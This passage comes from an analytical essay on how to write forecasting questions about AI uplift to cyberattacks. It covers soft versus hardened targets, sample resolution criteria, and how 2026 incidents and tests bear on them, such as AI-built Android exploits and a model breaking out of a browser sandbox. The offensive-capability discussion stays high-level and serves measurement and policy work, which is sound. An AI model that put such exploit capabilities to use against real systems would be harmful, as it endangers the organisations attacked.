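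Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, considers such disappointments typical. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that hackers depend on systems designed by other people, who can remove the hackers once they notice them. Hackers therefore face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effect, and control over it. Working faster leaves less time to learn the system and hide, so the effect is likely to be weaker or harder to control. A more damaging attack is more likely to attract attention or spread too far.

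Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major disruptive operations in Russia's conflict with Ukraine and concluded that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all five. NotPetya, for example, was intense, but its creators lost control of it and it spread around the world, including to companies in Russia.

AI might ease the trade-off. A model that can read the manuals for an unfamiliar control system and write code for it could save an attacker months of preparation. Bug discovery alone helps much less, because an attacker who finds another way into a power station still has to learn how the station works. The theory also gives little reassurance about attackers who don't care about control. Someone who wanted to cause as much damage as possible could release another NotPetya without worrying about where it spread, and might need only one working exploit.

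### Whether many small attacks add up

Attackers might also do strategic damage through many ordinary break-ins. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states can gain an advantage through continuous campaigns in which no single operation is serious enough to provoke a war. In 2024, for example, a United Nations panel reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies since 2017, worth about $3 billion. The companies were not strategic targets, but the money reportedly helped to fund North Korea's weapons programmes.

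Disruption adds up differently, because a country can usually cope with failures that are spread out over time. If attackers put *r* hospitals out of action each week and each takes *t* weeks to recover, the average number out of action at once is

*r* · *t*

If attackers hit two hospitals a week and each takes three weeks to recover, about six are down at any time. In a country with 1,000 hospitals, neighbouring hospitals could probably take the patients. If AI helped attackers hit 20 a week, 60 would be down. Those hospitals would compete for the same repair specialists, and if that doubled recovery time to six weeks, 120 would be down. Neighbouring hospitals might then run out of room, especially if the attacks were concentrated in one region.

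This is a plausible route from soft targets to a strategic loss, but the tenfold rise in attacks is an assumption. As with the criminal crew that already had 400 ways in, more bugs would not produce that rise unless the attackers also had the capacity to use them. A worm that exploited a bug in a program most hospitals share would get around that limit.

Overlapping failures that exhausted a country's spare capacity, such as emergency patients with no hospital able to take them, would be evidence that small attacks had added up to a strategic loss. For theft and spying, the evidence would be a lasting change in what a state can do, such as a weapons programme that stolen money kept going. A rising count of breaches would not be enough on its own. To attribute the loss to AI bug discovery, investigators would also have to trace enough of the break-ins to bugs that AI had found and show that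 older bugs or stolen passwords would not have worked on the same victims.

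## Which targets a forecasting question about uplift should name

Forecasters were already asking about AI cyberattacks in 2023. Many of their questions specify how much damage an attack must do, but few specify how well defended the target must be. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it shows uplift.

### What published questions leave open

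Several early questions appeared on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it didn't happen. Their question *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* used the same phrase but didn't name a type of victim.

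Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that an attack use language models "in some important way" and that it kill someone, cause $10 million in damage, or stop the basic work of a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth at least $100 million. This question also resolved no. Its criteria appear in a copy on Manifold, another forecasting site, titled *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) names no target in its headline.

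Under wording like this, an attack on a hospital's abandoned server counts just as much as one on a fully patched bank.

The most carefully specified of these questions is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in 19 countries before July 2026. The attacker had to have ties to a state, and the attack had to disrupt operations, for example by causing an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. Spying alone didn't count, so another Salt Typhoon would not have qualified. Precautionary shutdowns didn't count either, which would have excluded the Colonial Pipeline closure even if a state had been responsible. The final forecast was 4 percent, and the question resolved no.

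Even these criteria include nothing about patches or protections. They also required little evidence of AI's role, because a credible news report that called the attack "AI-assisted" was enough. One article in The Hacker News could have met that requirement for the PHP attack on firewalls.

Some questions use a developer's own rating instead. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* asked whether OpenAI would rate a model Medium or higher for cybersecurity by the end of 2025, and the answer was yes. A related survey asked about several of OpenAI's risk categories, but its question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

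The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is unusual in naming a specific and presumably well-defended target. It predicts that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, the files someone would need to run the model themselves.

Expert surveys can be more precise. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about "elite exploits". These exploits must run an attacker's code over a network with administrator rights, without any action by the victim, and work on more than 10 million systems. When respondents imagined a study in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in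 2026 roughly tripled.

The definition specifies the number of systems but doesn't require them to be up to date, so the exploit behind WannaCry qualifies even though Microsoft had already released a patch. The survey was also small, with 21 respondents in its first round and 17 in its second, and it predates Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

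Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, each specifying a type of attacker, target and attack. They used two pairs of models to compare small targets with large ones and see whether AI helps attackers move up to better-defended victims. The researchers assume that a target's type determines its defences. But size is a poor guide to how soft a target is, since Chinese hackers entered large phone companies through bugs that had been publicly known for years.

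LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of experts and forecasters, comes closest to measuring added harm. Respondents forecast the losses that cybercrime victims would report to the FBI if AI progressed slowly or rapidly. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 52 percent more. The survey doesn't separate losses by target, and many respondents expected fraud to drive the increase. Losses could therefore rise as predicted even if AI bug discovery contributed nothing.

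### What a question has to specify

Leaving out any of these details can change the answer.

| Detail | What the question should state |
|---|---|
| Patches | Which version each target runs, and on what date |
| Protections | Which ones are on, by name |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone can notice the attacker and remove them |
| Sampling | Who chooses the targets, and from what list |
| Result | Whether a bug report, crash, working exploit, break-in or financial loss counts |
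| Attacker | Their skill, time and money, and which AI they can use |
| Comparison | What the same attacker would achieve without AI |
| Judge | Who decides, on what evidence and by when |

A forecasting question should specify which software version a target is running, because "patched" is ambiguous. A machine that has downloaded a fix but not restarted may still be vulnerable, and Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service forces a restart only on day 11.

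"Protections on" can also mean different things for different targets. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ordinary programs had memory randomisation and stack canaries, while Chrome's JavaScript engine had randomisation and a sandbox. One Linux setting controlled whether ordinary programs could use a feature that exposes more of the kernel to attack. Turning that feature off gives attackers less code to search for bugs, but doesn't make any particular bug harder to exploit.

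Estimates of financial losses vary widely. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage, while the widely quoted figure is about $4 billion. The answer to a question with a $2 billion threshold would depend on which figure the judge used, so the question should say in advance whose estimate will be used.

The type of attacker matters because many more people are at the lower levels of skill. Halstead and Righetti's respondents estimated that between 10,000 and 100,000 people are individual professional hackers. If AI let a quarter of them write elite exploits, between 2,500 and 25,000 people could do something that now mostly requires a state. Giving the same ability to five states that already have it would add much less.

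Researchers also mean different things by "without AI". OpenAI suggests comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Murray and colleagues imagine attackers whose AI can't solve even the easiest task on a benchmark. LEAP compares two futures that both contain AI, so it leaves out whatever AI has already added. Forecasters who agree on everything else can give very different numbers because they use different comparisons.

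Even a careful author may miss an ambiguity. Halstead and Righetti had a small group answer drafts of their questions, and revised the wording twice after seeing how people understood it.

### Matching targets to purposes

The best target to name depends on what harm the forecaster cares about.

| Purpose | Targets to name | For | Against | How easy it is to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass crime | Unpatched systems that anyone can reach from the internet | Criminals attack them in large numbers | Someone has already found the bug, and old exploits may work | Fairly easy: scans can count vulnerable systems, though not all victims come forward |
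| Botnets | Routers and cameras without support | A new bug can stay useful for years | Default passwords and old bugs may be enough | Moderate: researchers can detect traffic from infected devices, but owners rarely notice |
| Data theft | Web applications that organisations build for themselves | Finding the bug is often most of the attack | Each site is different, and its owner can fix it overnight | Hard: these bugs rarely appear in public lists, and victims may not know about the theft |
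| Spying or sabotage | Fully patched systems with active monitoring | Success would give many attackers an ability that few have now | Spies often get in through old bugs, and sabotage takes more than an exploit | Hard in real attacks, but easy in a test |

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) supports choosing unpatched systems for questions about mass crime. It predicts that between 2026 and 2028 many criminals will use AI to adapt public exploits rather than find new bugs in an operating system's kernel. A question about unpatched systems would capture that change but reveal little about bug discovery. Custom web applications are the better choice for measuring bug discovery, although they are hard to observe. Researchers can partly solve this problem by testing AI on realistic copies of such applications.

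Spying and sabotage need separate questions. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The study found no single narrow technical bottleneck for such an attack, so testing whether AI can break into a patched computer would be a poor guide to this risk. The test would be a better guide to the risk of a worm, because the exploit is by far the hardest part of making one, according to Halstead and Righetti.

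### Three sample questions

The thresholds in these questions are suggestions, and a sponsor could change them. The soft-target question is about mass crime:

> In 2027, will criminals use AI to break into at least 100 organisations through a single vulnerability, without having to defeat any memory protection or sandbox? A break-in counts if the organisation was running the vulnerable software on a system anyone could reach from the internet, at least two days after the software's maker released a fix, and the attackers ran commands on the system or read private data. Any organisation counts, whether or not it monitored the system. The number of victims must come from a national cybersecurity agency or a company that investigated the attacks. The question makes no comparison with attackers who lack AI. By 31 March 2028, three judges named in advance will choose between "yes", "the attacks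 happened, but AI's role is unproven" and "no". To choose "yes", they need direct evidence that AI found the bug, worked it out from the patch or wrote the exploit.

Direct evidence could include the attackers' conversations with a model or a developer's records of their accounts. The judges should also publish which of the three tasks AI did, because only finding the bug is evidence about the value of discovery. Someone interested mainly in discovery could drop the two-day rule and instead require that the attackers' AI found the bug before anyone published it.

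The two-day rule matters because a seven-day rule could have excluded the PaperCut campaign, the most relevant recent case, which began four days after the public disclosure.

The hardened-target question relies on a test, because successful spies try not to leave evidence:

> By 31 December 2027, will an AI system break into at least three of ten hardened targets in an independent test? A government institute such as AISI publishes a list of 30 programs that each run on more than 10 million devices, such as browsers, phone operating systems and messaging apps. It then draws ten at random. On the morning of its test, each target runs the newest public version with its default protections on. A security team watches the target and can remove the attacker. The AI has 72 hours and $50,000 of computing for each target. It starts with no account or other access, but a simulated user opens any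 link it sends. To succeed, it must read a file that only an administrator can open, and still have access a day later. Staff can stop the test for safety reasons but can't suggest ideas. Three professional exploit developers attempt the same targets for the same time without AI. The answer is yes only if the AI also breaks into at least two more targets than they do. The institute judges the results and publishes every attempt. If it doesn't run the test, the question is void.

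The comparison with a human team makes this a question about uplift as well as ability. But it covers only three days of work by three people, so it can't measure how much AI would help a spy agency that can spend a year on one target.

The added-harm question uses insurance claims:

> In 2027, will break-ins at organisations with soft systems be at least 50 percent more common than a comparison group would suggest? Insurers sort their customers into two groups using internet scans from the start of 2025, and again using scans from the start of 2027. Customers in the exposed group have at least one unsupported internet-facing device or an unpatched vulnerability from the KEV catalogue. The comparison group has neither and resembles the exposed group in size and industry. Each group must have at least 200,000 customers. The insurers count confirmed break-ins that began with a software vulnerability,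 regardless of the attacker or the customer's protections and monitoring. An independent auditor checks the count by 30 June 2028. For a yes, break-ins must also have risen across the two groups combined, and investigators must examine a random sample of 200 break-ins from the exposed group in 2027 and find direct evidence in at least 20 that attackers used AI to find the bug or write the exploit.

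If *E* is the rate of break-ins in the exposed group and *C* is the rate in the comparison group, the rate to expect in the exposed group in 2027 is

*E*₂₀₂₅ · *C*₂₀₂₇ / *C*₂₀₂₅

Suppose the comparison group goes from 5 break-ins per 1,000 customers to 6, a rise of 20 percent. If the exposed group started at 20 per 1,000, it should reach 24. If it reaches 36 instead, break-ins are 50 percent more common than expected, which just meets the threshold.

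The groups must be large because break-ins are rare. With 10,000 customers, break-ins in the comparison group would rise from 50 to 60, which could easily happen by chance. With 200,000 customers, they would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, which is very unlikely to be chance. Insurers would probably have to pool their records to get enough customers.

A simple trend would be easier to use but could mislead. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with a vulnerability had already risen from 20 to 31 percent before the surge in AI bug-hunting. A question that counted any large rise as AI uplift would have resolved yes too early.

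If AI also helps attackers break into well-maintained organisations, the comparison group's break-in rate will rise too, making the added harm look smaller than it is. One very bad bug in a popular old firewall could make it look larger, even if AI had little to do with most of the attacks. The requirement that total break-ins rise accounts for the possibility that attackers just move from one group to the other.

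### How the same evidence affects each question

This table shows how five developments from 2026 should change a forecaster's estimate for each sample question.

| Evidence | Soft targets | Hardened targets | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PaperCut campaign hit hundreds of organisations | Much more likely | No effect | Slightly more likely |
| PHP attackers took over 24 or 25 firewalls, but mass attacks on websites largely failed | Almost no effect | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
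| GPT-5.6 Sol built 17 exploits for known Android bugs | Almost no effect | More likely | Almost no effect |
| GPT-6 Astra broke out of an up-to-date browser's sandbox | Slightly more likely | Much more likely | Almost no effect |
| Google's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited rose from about 11 a month to 18 | Slightly more likely | Unclear | Slightly more likely |

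The PaperCut campaign matters most for the soft-target question, and has no bearing on hardened targets, because the attackers reached hundreds of victims without defeating memory protections. It adds only a little to the case for added harm, since the attackers might have broken into many of the same organisations some other way. Even a soft-target question would probably resolve as "unproven" for a campaign exactly like it, because investigators only believe that the attackers used language models. By contrast, the exploit_agent server provided direct evidence of AI at work, but there is no published count of victims.

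The firewalls hit in the PHP attacks fall between soft and hardened targets. They don't meet the soft-target criteria, because the exploit had to defeat memory randomisation, and they weren't hardened, because they were unpatched. The attacks are a reason to slightly raise the estimated chance of success against hardened targets, since a group with some help from AI got past a real protection. They are also a reason to slightly lower the estimate for added harm, since tens of millions of vulnerable servers led to few known break-ins.

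The Android exploits defeated current protections on phones, so they count towards the hardened-target question. Their weight is limited because each started from an app already on the phone, access the sample question doesn't give the AI, and because no security team was watching. The exploits barely affect the other two estimates, because the soft-target question rules out the protections they defeated and the insurers' scans don't cover phones.

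Astra's browser attack is the strongest evidence for success against hardened targets. It took 41 hours, within the 72-hour limit, and required the user only to open a page. The answer still isn't certain, because Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and Astra often failed to avoid detection. A model this capable could also attack soft systems, but criminals would have to get around OpenAI's safeguards first. The test had no victims, so it gives forecasters almost no evidence about added harm.

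Google's figures come from real attacks, so they are relevant to the soft-target and added-harm questions. But they count vulnerabilities rather than victims, and they don't show what AI contributed. It is unclear what they imply for the hardened-target question, because the total doesn't separate bugs that required a bypass from those that didn't.

### How questions go wrong

Software makers keep adding protections, so a target that was hardened in 2026 may look weak in 2028. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* says that AI's cyber abilities are also changing faster than researchers can measure them. A question that uses a fixed version of the software measures how much AI has improved, while one that uses the newest version measures whether attackers are gaining on defenders. Testers can measure both by keeping a copy of each program from the day the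 question opens. If AI breaks into six of ten old versions but only two of ten new ones, AI has improved but defenders have mostly kept up.

Tests can also leave out protections in ways that are easy to miss. The models in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test attacked the JavaScript engine alone, and OpenAI's staff noticed only after Astra's first success that their copy of the browser lacked some defences. Lee and Brumley argue that turning off a protection changes which ability a test measures. A published list of settings helps, but testers should also check that each protection is on by trying an old exploit it ought to stop.

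A company testing its own model might choose an easy target to advertise the model, or a hard one to avoid a higher risk rating. An outside body should therefore draw the targets at random and publish the failures as well as the successes. Prize competitions are a cheaper alternative. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a bug in the current version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, even if the bug is already known. A forecaster could ask how many of these prizes go to exploits that AI wrote without expert help, if entrants have to disclose how they used AI.

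Bug counts are easy to obtain, but forecasters should ask about bugs, crashes, exploits and break-ins separately, and use only break-ins or losses as evidence of harm. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. A question about serious bugs would have shown a big advance. But the model could exploit hardly any of them, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla fixed some of the bugs within hours, so the discoveries probably made Firefox users safer.

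Loss figures also have gaps. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that Americans told the FBI about nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, of which $893 million, or about 4 percent, came from complaints that mentioned AI. Victims can often recognise a faked voice, but they can't know whether AI found the bug in their firewall. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) concludes that no single source is likely to cover all cybercrime. Forecasters can still use one source if they ask only about that source's figures. The Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts*, for example, predicted the number of ransomware attacks that organisations would report to Britain's cybersecurity agency. A change in reporting rules could change such a figure even if crime stayed the same, so the question should specify how it resolves if the rules change.

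The hardest problem is proving what AI did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident reports rarely allow researchers to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Judges who accept a newspaper's description, as the RAND criteria allowed, may credit AI for an attack in which it only translated an email, while judges who demand proof may answer "no" after an attack that AI mostly carried out. The "unproven" answer in the soft-target question avoids both errors. Forecasters who give 10 percent to "yes" and 40 percent to "unproven" show that they expect large attacks but doubt anyone will be able to establish AI's role.

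Proof that attackers used AI doesn't show that they needed it. Manifold's question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". That is the right test for uplift, but judges can seldom apply it to a single attack because they can't observe what the attacker would have done without AI. They can apply it to averages, either by comparing people with and without AI in a test or by comparing similar groups of victims over time.

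### One combined question or a pair

A sponsor might prefer to ask a single question, such as whether AI will provide significant cyber uplift against either soft or hardened targets. A single question is simpler and attracts more attention than two narrow ones, and it suits a decision that would be the same in both cases. For example, both routes to OpenAI's High threshold lead to the same safeguards.

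The disadvantage is that a combined forecast can hide complete disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of yes on soft targets and 20 percent on hardened targets, while another gives 20 percent on soft targets and 60 percent on hardened ones. If the two outcomes are independent, both forecasters arrive at the same chance that at least one will happen:

1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 68%

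The first forecaster would advise a government to replace old routers, and the second would advise it to worry about its best-protected networks. Someone who saw only the 68 percent would not know which advice to follow.

A pair of questions makes the disagreement visible but gives forecasters and judges more work. Some questions already attract few people, such as the one about generative AI playing a causal role, which had three forecasters. A pair can also miss cases like the PHP attacks, where the target is unpatched but still has protections that the attacker must defeat. A third question could cover those targets, or the sponsor could widen the hardened-target question to include them and report the results separately.

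The pair of questions is worth the extra effort in a dispute about whether bug discovery is enough, because the two sides expect different answers. The sponsor should also ask the added-harm question if it can get the data, since neither question in the pair measures how much total harm AI adds. A sponsor who can ask only one question should choose the targets that matter to its decision. An insurer of small businesses would learn most from a question about unpatched systems, and a foreign ministry from one about monitored, fully updated systems.
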